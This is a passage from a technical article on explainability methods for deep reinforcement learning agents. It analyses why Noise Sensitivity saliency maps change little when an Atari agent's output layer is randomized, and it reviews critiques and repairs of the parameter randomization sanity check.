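| Noise Sensitivity Chosen Action | Blurred circle | 1 − q(I′), chosen action | High |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Black square | 1 − q(I′), chosen action | High |

They left out a variant with both changes because it would amount to Occlusion Sensitivity with circles instead of squares.

Replacing the blur with black made little difference to the results, but replacing the score "immensely increased the dependence on the learned parameters". In the earlier version, the variant with the new score did well on all three similarity measures, as did Occlusion Sensitivity. The blur is therefore not the cause, since a method can run the same network on the same blurred frames and still depend strongly on the output layer if it scores the results differently.

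This is good evidence that the score causes the problem, but the new score differs from the old one in two ways. It counts one action instead of all of them, and it keeps the sign of the change, which squaring removes. When the output weights become random, some regions may switch from raising the Q-value to lowering it. This changes the map if the score keeps the sign, but may not if the score is squared. Multiplying the whole map by −1 doesn't correct for this when only some of the regions switch.

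To separate the two effects, one would need a variant that squares the change in the chosen action alone:

S(λ) = ½ (q(I) − q(I′))²

Huber and colleagues did not include a variant that squares the change for a single action. If its maps depended on the output layer as much as those of the Chosen Action variant, the number of actions would explain the difference between that variant and the original Noise Sensitivity. If they changed as little as the original maps, squaring would explain it. The other methods in the study can't settle the question, because Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE, LIME and SARFA all focus on one action and none of them squares the change.

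Huber and colleagues think the difference arises because the original score takes all actions into account and so "measures a general increase in entropy" in the output layer, whereas the score for the chosen action captures a more specific change. This is a conjecture. They did not measure entropy, and the formula computes a squared distance instead. They point out that Puri and colleagues, who developed SARFA, had already criticized Noise Sensitivity for mixing all the actions together, and they describe their own results as the first computational evidence for this criticism.

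### How far the result extends

All four agents are deep Q-networks with five layers of weights. Greydanus and colleagues designed Noise Sensitivity for actor-critic agents, whose logits, unlike Q-values, contain no estimate of how good the state is. The method could behave differently with logits, so the result may not apply to actor-critic agents.

In the earlier version, Huber and colleagues expected the results of the randomization test to be largely independent of the type of agent because all the methods are model-agnostic, and they planned to try other architectures. A model-agnostic method can run on any model, but its maps won't necessarily depend on the output layer to the same degree in each one. The published study still uses only deep Q-networks. So does the chapter in Huber's dissertation, which isn't a replication because it presents the same experiment on the same four games.

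The test also had fewer independent samples than states. The confidence intervals in the plots are very narrow, but they only measure how much the results vary between states. Each game had only one trained agent, and training a second Breakout agent or drawing a different set of random weights could shift the results for all 1,000 Breakout states at once. The states also seem to come from continuous play, in which neighboring frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 unrelated states would. The large difference between the two ways of scoring is unlikely to be an accident of this kind, since it appeared in the combined results from four separately trained agents. Smaller differences between the methods are less certain.

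The finding about Noise Sensitivity also concerns only the first step of the cascade, so Noise Sensitivity maps may still depend on the features that the lower layers compute. Huber and colleagues could have tested this by randomizing single layers independently, but they did not.

Huber and colleagues expect the finding to hold for agents with other kinds of input, such as recommendation systems, as long as the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. This is reasonable because the score uses only the outputs, so it works the same way whether the input is a game screen or a table of numbers. Agents with continuous actions, such as the force to apply to a robot's joint, would require changes to the methods. The study did not test agents with other kinds of input or continuous actions.

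## Why does the noise-based map change so little when the final layer is randomized?

The map most likely changes little because Noise Sensitivity mainly measures how far a blur moves the network's features. It sums the squared changes in all the outputs. With random output weights, that sum is still roughly proportional to the squared size of the change in the features. At the first step of a cascade, the features still come from trained layers, so the map can stay much the same.

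This explanation is an original derivation from the formula for the score, not a published result. Huber and colleagues attribute their finding to entropy, which is a different quantity. The algebra is exact, but whether it explains the Atari result depends on properties of the trained agents that they did not measure.

### From outputs to features

Suppose that blurring a region changes the features from h to h′, and write Δh = h − h′. The list of all outputs is π(I) = Wh + b, so it changes by

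π(I) − π(I′) = (Wh + b) − (Wh′ + b) = WΔh

The constants b cancel. Putting this into the Noise Sensitivity formula gives

S = ½ ‖WΔh‖² = ½ Δhᵀ WᵀW Δh = ½ Σ (w_a · Δh)², with the sum running over all actions a

Here w_a is the row of W for action a, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix.

The final layer affects the score only through WᵀW, which stays the same when the rows of W, one per action, are reordered. Swapping the weights and constants for "left" and "right" therefore makes the agent go left wherever it used to go right, but doesn't change any Noise Sensitivity map. Reversing all the signs in a row also leaves the maps unchanged, although it turns every rise in that action's Q-value into a fall.

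Now replace W with independent random weights that have mean zero and variance σ². For one row,

(w · Δh)² = Σ Σ w_i w_j Δh_i Δh_j, with the sums running over all pairs of features i and j

When i and j differ, w_i w_j is zero on average. When they are the same, it is σ² on average. What remains is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of Δh, which is σ²‖Δh‖². Adding up the rows for all |A| actions gives the expected score:

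E[S] = ½ |A| σ² ‖Δh‖²

The factor ½|A|σ² is the same for every region, so it doesn't affect the ranking. On average, the randomized agent's map therefore ranks regions by how far perturbing them moves the trained features.

By contrast, the score for a single action, w · Δh, has a mean of zero and a random sign. A region that changes the features a lot gets a score far from zero, but is as likely to rank at the bottom of the map as at the top.

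The mean is zero if the action is chosen before the weights are drawn. If the map instead explains whichever action the randomized agent prefers, that action's row will tend to point in the same direction as h, since such rows give the largest Q-values. With 18 actions, the largest random Q-value lies on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Single-action maps would then vary less between random draws. Huber and colleagues still found a large change in these maps, so the effect can't have been strong enough to hide it.

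### An example with four regions

Take a network with two features and two actions, and four regions of the input. The trained rows of W are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, −1), and the random rows that replace them are (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Blurring region A changes the features by (4, 0). With the trained weights, the two Q-values change by 4 and 2, and the score is ½ (16 + 4) = 10. The other scores follow in the same way:

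| Region | Δh | Noise Sensitivity, trained | Noise Sensitivity, random | First action, trained | First action, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 10 | 16 | 4 | −4 |
| B | (0, 3) | 5.625 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| C | (1, 2) | 3.125 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noise Sensitivity ranks the regions A, B, C, D before and after randomization, so its rank correlation is 1. The order in the map for the first action changes from A, C, B, D to B, C, D, A. The rank correlation for this map is −0.4, or 0.4 after the sign flip that Huber and colleagues allow. The absolute values of the randomized scores are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and using them raises the correlation with the original map to 0.8.

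Blurring region D doesn't change the features, so the region scores zero whatever the final layer's weights are. This is an instance of a general limit on how much maps can change, which Binder and colleagues describe.

The example is an extreme case because the two rows of each matrix are perpendicular and equally long. This makes WᵀW a multiple of the identity matrix, 1.25 times for the trained weights and 2 times for the random ones. Randomizing the weights therefore multiplies every score by 1.6, and the two maps are identical after rescaling. In a real network, the maps would agree less closely because random weights preserve the ranking only approximately, and the scores from the trained weights may not follow the size of Δh.

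### How well random weights keep the ranking

The expected score is an average over many draws of the weights, whereas a randomization test usually uses a single draw. How far one draw can stray from that average is a standard question about random matrices. *Sparse Random Matrices for Dimensionality Reduction* (Mackenzie, 2025) explains, with proofs, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss theorem, which states that multiplying points by a random matrix approximately preserves the distances between them if the output has enough dimensions. Each output provides an independent estimate of the squared length, and adding the squares averages these estimates. The weights don't have to follow a bell curve; they can also be +1 or −1, chosen by coin flips, and the random rows in the example could be such a draw.

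This theory fits a final layer well because the layer is purely linear; the output layer of a deep Q-network, for example, has no ReLU. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, study whole networks of random layers and find that the ReLU units make each layer shrink some distances more than others, depending on the angle between the points. Without the ReLU, a random layer is a random projection, which preserves distances.

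However, the final layer also has very few outputs. If its weights are normally distributed, the sum of squares follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per output. For |A| actions, the standard deviation is √(2/|A|) times the mean, which is 71 percent of the mean for 4 actions and 33 percent for 18. The bound in Mackenzie's proof guarantees that a squared length is within 50 percent of its expected value 95 percent of the time only if there are at least 119 outputs. Giryes and colleagues make a related exception for the last layer of a classifier, which has too few outputs to recover the layer's input from them.

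A random final layer preserves the order of the regions more easily than the exact lengths of the feature changes. Suppose perturbing one region moves the features twice as far as perturbing another, and in a perpendicular direction. If the final layer's weights are drawn from a normal distribution, the region with the larger movement gets the higher Noise Sensitivity score about 90 percent of the time with 4 actions and 99.7 percent with 18. When two regions move the features by nearly the same amount, either order is about equally likely. Most Atari frames contain large empty areas and a few important objects, so many pairs of regions probably differ by much more than a factor of two.

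If this is right, randomizing the output layer should change the maps less in games with more actions, which would be easy to check. Huber and colleagues plot their results separately for each game, but with only one agent per game, a difference between games could have many other causes. A better check would take a single trained agent and compute the score from random output layers of different sizes.

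### When trained weights give a different map

Randomizing the final layer's weights makes the map follow ‖Δh‖. The test compares this map with the trained one, so the two are similar only if the trained map also roughly follows ‖Δh‖. Training can produce weights for which it doesn't.

Suppose both trained rows in the example are (1, 0). The network then ignores the second feature, and the trained scores are 16, 0, 1 and 0. Region B scores 0 because it changes only the second feature. The same random rows as before still give scores of 16, 9, 5 and 0, which puts B in second place, so the rank correlation between the trained and randomized scores is 0.63 instead of 1. Noise Sensitivity therefore depends on which features the final layer uses, but not on how the layer assigns them to actions.

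In real networks, some changes in the features always leave every output the same. A layer with 18 outputs and 256 features can respond to at most 18 independent directions of change, and a change perpendicular to all its rows has no effect. A random layer responds to different directions, so randomizing the layer should change the map more than in the example, where the two outputs respond to any change in the two features.

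Training may reduce the mismatch. The error signal passes through W before it reaches the lower layers, so at each step it pushes h only in directions spanned by the rows of W. The trained features may therefore come to vary mostly in directions that the outputs use. This is plausible for the Atari agents, but confirming it would require measuring their features.

There is evidence that the trained weights of image classifiers can come close to the example. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues long enough, the rows of the final layer tend toward equal lengths and equal pairwise angles. Such rows are not quite orthogonal, but they weight every direction they span equally, so a squared score over all classes would depend only on the size of the feature change within those directions. The average features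 of each class converge to the same arrangement. However, a blurred image need not behave like a training image, and a Q-network learns a different task.

Evidence on Q-networks suggests that the rows are similar, as in the example where both were (1, 0). Wang and colleagues report that after training on the game Seaquest, the gap between the best and second-best Q-values averaged roughly 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, likewise start from the observation that the values of different actions in a state are often correlated and may be similar.

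The constants b can't produce this pattern alone. They are the same in every state, and Huber and colleagues saw their Pac-Man agent's Q-values vary from around 1 in some states to around 50 in others. If all the actions' values rise and fall together by that much, the rows must respond in much the same way to whatever changes in the features. One can write each row as w_a = u + v_a, with a large shared part u and a small part v_a of its own. Then

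S ≈ ½ |A| (u · Δh)²

and the trained map shows mostly the squared change in a single quantity. Such a map still tends to give higher scores to regions that move the features further, but it follows ‖Δh‖ more loosely than a score spread over many different rows. If the rows of the Atari agents really are this similar, the derivation predicts only a partial resemblance between the trained and the randomized maps. Since the published results are plots of averages, they leave room for that.

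Maps would also change little under any random weights if every region moved the features along the same line, but the feature changes in Huber and colleagues' agents must point in several clearly different directions. If the regions moved the features by (4, 0), (3, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0), for instance, any row w would give scores proportional to 4, 3, 1 and 0. Noise Sensitivity would keep its ranking, and so would a single action's score, apart from a possible reversal of the whole map. Huber and colleagues correct for such reversals, so they would have seen little change in the single-action maps too, but those maps changed a great deal.

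A network design by Nagarajan and colleagues would allow a sharper test. It adds a fixed layer after the usual output layer of a deep Q-network. By default, this layer multiplies the mean of the outputs by |A| + 1, or 19 for 18 actions, and leaves the differences between them unchanged. If one randomized the learned layer just below it, about 95 percent of the expected Noise Sensitivity score would come from the mean. The score would then behave almost like the square of one output, so the map should change more than it does for an ordinary deep Q-network with the same number of actions.

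### Pooling and squaring

Because the Chosen Action variant both dropped the other actions and kept the signs, it can't show by itself that the remedy is to focus on a specific action, as Huber and colleagues conclude. To support that conclusion fully, they would have needed two more variants as controls:

- a squared score for the chosen action alone, ½ (w · Δh)²
- a signed sum over all the actions, Σ (w_a · Δh)

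The derivation predicts both outcomes. The signed sum equals (Σ w_a) · Δh, and a sum of random rows is also a random row, so its score has mean zero and a random sign, like a single action's. Summing over actions without squaring therefore doesn't protect the map against random weights. Squaring protects it somewhat, even for one action, because a region that moves the features far can no longer rank at the bottom of the map just because its score is negative. Summing several squares then averages out much of the remaining randomness.

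The next table compares all four scores. The middle column uses the four regions and the weights from the first example, and allows for a sign flip. The last column gives the probability that a region ranks above another that moves the features half as far in a perpendicular direction, when the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve.

| Score | Rank correlation in the example | Larger movement ranks higher |
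|---|---|---|
| One action, signed | 0.4 | 50% |
| All actions, signed sum | 0.63 | 50% |
| One action, squared | 0.8 | 70% |
| All actions, squared | 1 | 90% (4 actions) to 99.7% (18 actions) |

Four regions and one draw of weights are too few for the exact correlations to mean much. The difference between 0.4 and 0.63 is due to chance, since both signed scores behave alike on average. The probabilities are more informative, and they suggest that squaring and pooling both contribute. Squaring the score for one action raises the probability from 50 to 70 percent, and pooling the squares raises it further.

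If this is right, a signed sum over all the actions would pass the randomization test about as well as the Chosen Action variant, even though it doesn't focus on any one action. But it would explain the agent's choice poorly. For a deep Q-network, the signed sum is the change in the mean Q-value multiplied by the number of actions, and the mean reflects how good the actions are overall, not which one the agent prefers. The Chosen Action variant changed two separate properties of the map, its sensitivity to the final layer and whether it explains a particular action.

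The dispute over Integrated Gradients is outside evidence that losing the signs matters by itself. Those maps explain one class at a time, so they involve no pooling, yet Sundararajan and Taly found that they look much less sensitive to random weights when the signs are dropped. With random weights, each Integrated Gradients score is a pixel's brightness times something close to random, and each single-action score here is likewise the length of Δh times something random. Dropping the sign makes the factor that doesn't depend on the random weights (brightness or length) visible in the map.

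An older criticism of Noise Sensitivity concerns only the pooling. In *Explain Your Move*, which introduces SARFA, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object that Noise Sensitivity's scores "aggregate the change over all actions" and so mark features that are irrelevant to the action being explained. They contrast it with a method by Iyer and colleagues that takes the plain difference Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a) for the chosen action a, where s′ is the altered state. This comparison, too, changes both pooling and squaring. Their criticism is also about what a map marks when the network is fully trained, which a test with random weights can't show. The randomization result partly supports the criticism, because a score that hardly depends on which action is which can't be specific to an action. It doesn't show that pooling alone is the cause.

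Anyone with access to the inside of the network could also test the derivation without a new scoring rule. They would record h for each blurred frame and draw a map of ‖Δh‖², which doesn't involve the final layer. If this map closely resembles the trained agent's Noise Sensitivity map, the explanation holds for that agent. If the two maps differ substantially but the Noise Sensitivity map still changes little when the final layer is randomized, something else must explain why.

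### Squared distance is not entropy

Huber and colleagues suggest that entropy is the cause. Entropy is defined for probabilities, so one first has to convert the Q-values with a softmax. The score and the entropy then often disagree.

If an agent has two actions with Q-values of 3 and 4, and a blur raises both by 10, the softmax probabilities stay at about 0.27 and 0.73, so the entropy doesn't change. The Noise Sensitivity score is ½ (100 + 100) = 100. If another agent has Q-values of 2 and 0, and a blur lowers the first to 0, the entropy rises from about 0.37 to 0.69, the maximum for two actions, but the score is only 2.

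The score can also be large when entropy falls. If a blur changes the first agent's Q-values from 3 and 4 to 3 and 14, the agent becomes almost certain of the second action and the entropy drops nearly to zero, but the score is 50. The score doesn't show whether entropy rose or fell, because swapping the original and blurred frames leaves the score unchanged but turns an increase in entropy into a decrease.

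A score based on actual entropy would probably not have the weakness that Huber and colleagues found. For small changes in the outputs, the change in entropy is approximately g · WΔh, where g lists how strongly the entropy responds to each output. This equals (Wᵀg) · Δh, a signed score with a single set of weights. With a random final layer, those weights point in a roughly random direction, so the map should change about as much as a single action's map. (The approximation fails when all the outputs are nearly equal, because entropy is then near its maximum and g is close to zero.) So the entropy explanation, taken literally, would predict the opposite of what the experiment found.

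The word may be meant loosely, to mean any general disturbance of the outputs. In that sense, the conjecture is close to the derivation, where the score also measures overall movement rather than a change specific to one action. The difference still matters for repairing the method. For instance, subtracting the mean from the Q-values before squaring would remove shifts like the one from 3 and 4 to 13 and 14, which don't affect entropy. But the result would still be a sum of squares over all the actions. With random weights, its expected value is ½ (|A| − 1) σ² ‖Δh‖², so it would still increase with the movement of the features.

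### The actor and the critic

Greydanus and colleagues' agents provide some evidence against the idea that these maps show little more than how much the features change. Their network has four convolutional layers and a 256-unit memory layer, followed by a final layer with one output per action and one for the critic. The actor and critic therefore share the same features, and their maps use the same blurred frames, so the maps would be identical if both showed only ‖Δh‖².

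Greydanus and colleagues write that the regions most important to the actor are generally "very different from those of the critic". In Breakout, the actor's map came to mark the ball and the paddle as training progressed, while the critic's marked the upper left corner, where the agent was tunneling through the bricks. In one Space Invaders frame, the actor's map marks the alien that the agent is about to aim at, and the critic's marks one it has just shot. Since the actor and critic share everything below the final layer, these differences must come from the final layer's weights.

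The four-region example can reproduce this. If the actor has the two trained rows from before and the critic has the row (0, 1), the actor's scores are 10, 5.625, 3.125 and 0, so region A matters most to the actor. The critic's scores are ½ (v · Δh)², where v is its row. These are 0, 4.5, 2 and 0, so region A doesn't matter to the critic. A squared score can clearly depend on the trained weights when those weights ignore some of the features.

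This limits the derivation but doesn't contradict it. The differences show that at least one of the two trained maps departs from ‖Δh‖², probably the critic's. The critic's score squares the change in a single output, which follows the size of the feature change only loosely, whereas the actor's score sums the squared changes for all actions. Greydanus and colleagues also compared the maps by eye, on frames they selected, and didn't calculate how similar the maps were. They used actor-critic agents, which Huber and colleagues didn't test.

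The randomization test would be particularly useful on such an agent because the critic's score is already a squared score for a single output, which is one of the two missing controls. One would redraw the final layer's weights many times and compare the actor's and critic's maps with the originals each time. If squaring alone keeps maps stable, the critic's map should change about as little as the actor's. The derivation predicts that the critic's map will change more, and that the difference will grow with the number of actions.

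## Is it always a fault when a map survives randomization?

It isn't always a fault when a map survives randomization. Some parts of an input don't affect a network's features, and a correct map should give those parts a low score whatever final layer the network has. Binder and colleagues criticize the parameter randomization test on this basis. They accept that an explanation should depend on the network's weights, so the test can still show whether randomization has any effect on a map. But they argue that it can't be used to rank methods by how much their maps change, because even a perfect map should change only partly.

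### Irrelevant regions stay irrelevant

Write φ for the layers that keep their trained weights and g for the layers above them that become random, so that the network's output is g(φ(x)). If only the final layer is random, φ(x) is the list of features h. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose φ doesn't respond to pixel i, so that changing the pixel leaves φ(x) the same.
2. Then g(φ(x)) stays the same too, whether g is trained or random.
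3. A faithful map gives a low score to any pixel that the output doesn't respond to.
4. A faithful map therefore gives pixel i a low score both before and after randomization.

For perturbation-based maps, this holds exactly, as with region D in the earlier example, which scored zero with any final layer.

To illustrate the argument, Binder and colleagues randomized every layer above layer 12 in VGG-16, an image classifier, and kept the lower layers as trained. They repeated this with five random seeds and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Skin, grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and a flagstick still stood out. A map of the summed activations at layer 12, which doesn't involve the random layers, already left the uniform surfaces mostly blank. This demonstration used only a few pictures, so it doesn't show how much of a typical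 map's similarity comes from irrelevant regions.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, ran the cascading test on 40 images with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The rank correlation with the original maps was 0.75 after the classifier was randomized and 0.81 after the last block of features was randomized too. It fell to 0.32 when the next blocks were randomized, and was 0.26 for a fully random network. These results fit Binder and colleagues' argument better than *FedXCrop*'s own conclusion, which is that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because low-level image structure determines much of the map. The maps stayed similar as long as most of the learned features were intact, and the correlation dropped while the early layers, which pick up low-level structure, still had their trained weights.

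### Strong activations and skip connections

Randomization from the top also tends to preserve which activations matter most. Suppose every activation in one group is at least K times as large as any activation in another. Multiply all of them by random weights from a bell curve with mean zero, and add up each group. If the sum for the large activations is positive, the probability that the sum for the small ones is at least as high is no more than

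P = ½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S / n_L))

where n_S and n_L are the numbers of small and large activations. With K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3 percent. If there are nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is about 9 percent. Regions with strong activations are therefore likely to contribute most to the output of a random layer too, even though the output itself changes a lot.

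This theorem concerns the size of a single neuron's activation. Noise Sensitivity measures changes in activations, so an object that activates the network strongly can still get a low score if blurring hardly alters it. The corresponding result for changes is the expected score derived earlier, which grows with the squared size of the change in the features.

Binder and colleagues also point to skip connections, which many image classifiers use to carry a signal around a layer and add it back afterwards. Near a given input, one can approximate the output of such a network as

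f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

where only A depends on the random weights θ. They randomized one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, a classifier with skip connections, and found that the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated. The LRP maps barely changed. When they separated the two paths, the part of the map that came through the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the smaller part that came through the random weights changed a lot. In this case, a map that changed completely would be wrong, because the network still computes much the same thing.

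That defense doesn't apply to Noise Sensitivity on the Atari agents. Nothing bypasses the output layer of an ordinary deep Q-network, so randomizing that layer replaces all of the agent's preferences among actions.

### When two tests disagree

A conflict between two ways of evaluating maps prompted the criticism. Binder and colleagues compared several methods on three image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the randomization test, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than three gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, and Integrated Gradients.

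They then ran an occlusion test, which replaces the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image with patches from a blurred copy and records how the predicted probability falls. If a map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient-based methods on this test.

Part of the explanation is that SSIM favors noisy maps, as mentioned earlier. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps not negatively correlated with the original, those statistically unrelated to it, such as random maps, have the lowest expected SSIM. The same is true of rank correlation. Mean squared difference has a similar problem. For two normalized maps with an average score of zero, it reaches its maximum of 2 when the maps are unrelated, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients maps came close to 2. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like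 noise, so one can't tell how much of the change in their maps comes from the new weights.

The occlusion test is also imperfect. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that it produces implausible images, and that different ways of altering a patch give different results. It also favors perturbation-based maps, because it largely repeats the procedure that produced them. Huber and colleagues left out a similar deletion test for Atari agents for this reason.

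They used an insertion metric instead, which starts with a fully altered frame, restores the highest-scoring pixels first and records how the agent's output recovers. Noise Sensitivity did poorly on this metric as well as under randomization, whereas it should have done well here if it were in the same position as Guided Backpropagation. When the altered pixels were black, its average score for the Q-value was 0.66 in Pac-Man and 0.58 in Frostbite, barely above the 0.53 and 0.51 of random maps. Occlusion Sensitivity scored 3.08 and 5.65.

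That comparison favors Occlusion Sensitivity, which makes its maps with black squares. When the altered pixels had random values, Noise Sensitivity beat Occlusion Sensitivity in six of eight comparisons (four games, with the Q-value and the advantage measured separately). But random maps beat Noise Sensitivity in five of the eight, so this is weak support for either method. The results also don't include the Chosen Action variant, so they can't show whether scoring a single action made the maps more faithful as well as more changeable.

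### Dependence on the task

Whether a method passes a randomization test can also depend on the network's task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, use MNIST as an example. Each picture contains one digit on a black background, so a correct map for a trained network should mark the digit. An untrained network may well respond to the digit too, since there is nothing else in the picture. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were perfect.

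They describe this as confounding: the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. To break the link, they designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from the map of an untrained network:

- One network learned to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- Two networks saw digits that often had a rectangle or circle added. One had to name the digit, and the other had to identify the added shape.
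- A network saw pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and had to name the one that belonged to a certain group of five classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77 percent.

Guided Backpropagation passed the test on all of these tasks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while an untrained network's map marked both photographs. The plain gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld suggested that the test may be too weak to distinguish such methods.

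Their evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, and their comparison networks had not learned the task at any layer. So the experiments show that Guided Backpropagation maps can reflect what a network has learned, but not that they depend on the final layer. The confounding is also a less convincing defense of Noise Sensitivity, because a Pac-Man frame contains several objects, including ghosts, pellets and a score, that different output layers could make more or less important. And the Chosen Action variant changed much more on the same agents and frames.

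The type of data may matter too. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested an Inception image classifier and a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT, and concluded that maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. However, they relied mainly on different measures for the two, SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The typical rank correlation after randomization was close to zero for both, so SSIM may account for much of the difference.

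### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two repairs in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and evaluated them in detail in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

The Smooth Model Parameter Randomisation Test (Smooth MPRT) averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. This removes much of the noise that made gradient maps look as if they had changed. The SSIM of gradient maps after randomization rose strongly, while LRP with the z⁺ rule and Guided Backpropagation were barely affected. The largest difference between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

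**Efficient MPRT** doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after the whole network has become random:

q = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map should become more complex. This test ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the original result. However, it can't detect when a highlighted area only moves, because a histogram contains no positions. If the bright spot on an agent's map moved from the ball to the paddle but kept its shape, the entropy would stay the same and q would be zero.

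Hedström and colleagues also tried randomizing from the bottom up, which Binder and colleagues had suggested because it destroys the features first. In either order, randomizing a single layer reduced the classifiers' accuracy to chance. But every method's maps changed more when the randomization started at the bottom, including those of Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomization from the top.

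To check whether the repairs help, they scored each test on how well it withstands small disturbances and reacts to large ones, with 1 as the best score. The original test did not come first in any of 16 comparisons, but the margins were often small, and all three tests scored between 0.52 and 0.74. Every method they tested passed the yes-or-no version of the test, since all the maps changed to some degree.

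None of these repairs randomizes the final layer alone, as the first step of a top-down cascade does. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network, and a bottom-up cascade reaches the final layer last, when the features are already random. Noise Sensitivity maps would probably change a lot under either test because they depend on the features, but that change wouldn't show whether the maps also depend on how the agent uses its features to choose an action.

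Recent papers differ in how far they accept this criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports similarities for fully randomized networks. However, it still uses rank correlation, which has the same weakness when maps are noisy. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 but treats the result only as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stays closer to the original reading. It holds that a method whose maps don't change substantially is not explaining the model, though a method that passes the test may still be uninformative.

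An explanation can also change completely at the first step. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains image classifiers by the contributions of parts of the image and pairs of parts. Randomizing only the class prototypes, the learned reference points for each class, reduced the rank correlation from 1 to 0 for photographs of both birds and aircraft. Accuracy fell from about 92 percent to 1.5 percent. The contributions add up to the class's logit almost exactly, so noise in the method can't explain the change. A faithful explanation therefore doesn't have to keep its ranking when the top of the network is random, at least if it scores parts instead of every pixel.

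### How far the criticism excuses Noise Sensitivity

Some of the similarity that Huber and colleagues found between the maps of trained and randomized agents is correct, because a faithful map should leave the uniformly black areas of a frame blank for any agent.

A Noise Sensitivity map of a randomized agent correctly shows how far each blur moves that agent's Q-values taken together. If the same blurs move the Q-values most before and after randomization, the two maps should be alike. The method is then faithful to its output target in both cases, and the fault is in using its maps to explain why the agent preferred one action to another.

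The argument about irrelevant regions doesn't by itself explain why the Chosen Action variant changed so much more. Both versions used the same agents and blurred frames, so the same regions were blank for both. But blank regions raise the rank correlation when squaring removes the score's sign, as black pixels do in Sundararajan and Taly's analysis. If 80 percent of the regions are blank and the other regions' scores before and after randomization are unrelated, the average correlation is about 0.98 for squared scores and 0 for signed scores that are positive as often as negative.

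So blank regions could account for part of the difference between the two versions, at least on this measure, but the published results don't show how much. They also don't show that the version that changed more is more faithful. A signed sum over all the actions should change about as much, and it would explain the agent's choice poorly.

### A fairer control

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing maps only over inputs to which the network responds. For perturbation-based maps this is simple if one has access to the features:

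1. Record the features h for the original frame and for every blurred frame, and compute the size of each change, ‖Δh‖.
2. Leave out the regions where ‖Δh‖ is close to zero.
3. Randomize the final layer many times, and compare the trained and randomized maps over the remaining regions only. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, repeats its randomization with five seeds.
4. Compare squared scores with squared scores and signed scores with signed scores.

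This removes the blank regions, but a Noise Sensitivity map could still survive because some of the remaining regions move the features much further than others. To remove that effect as well, one can divide each score by the squared size of the change:

S / ‖Δh‖² = ½ ‖WΔh‖² / ‖Δh‖²

The result depends on the direction in which the features move, not how far, so it shows what the final layer adds. In the earlier example with four regions, the three that moved the features had scores of 10, 5.625 and 3.125. Dividing these by 16, 9 and 5 gives 0.625 each time, so the trained final layer did not affect their ranking. If both trained rows are (1, 0) instead, the results are 1, 0 and 0.2, which shows that the layer gives more weight to the first feature.

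For a real agent, a nearly flat map after this division would confirm that Noise Sensitivity measures little more than how far the features move. Clear differences between regions would mean that the trained final layer affects the scores. One could then randomize that layer and check whether the differences disappear, without counting the blank areas of the screen as evidence against the method.

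## How does the choice of output change what the map marks?

Changing the output target can reverse the order in which a map ranks the regions, even if the network, the input and the alterations stay the same.

Suppose an agent has three actions, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and takes the first. Altering region X of the screen lowers all three values by 1. Altering region Y lowers only the first value, from 2 to 0.5. Altering region Z raises the third value from 0 to 2 and leaves the other two alone. Five ways of scoring these changes give the following results:

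| Region | New Q-values | Half the squared distance | Fall in the chosen Q-value | Fall in its advantage | Rise in softmax entropy | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1.125 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Z | (2, 1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The squared distance ranks the regions Z, X, Y, and the fall in the chosen Q-value ranks them Y, X, Z, which is exactly the reverse. The other three scores put Y first and X last. The rankings disagree because each column answers a different question:

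- Half the squared distance, the Noise Sensitivity score, measures how far the Q-values move altogether. Z comes first because squaring makes one change of 2 count for more than three changes of 1.
- The fall in the chosen Q-value measures how much less reward the agent expects from the first action. Altering Z doesn't affect that value, so Z scores 0.
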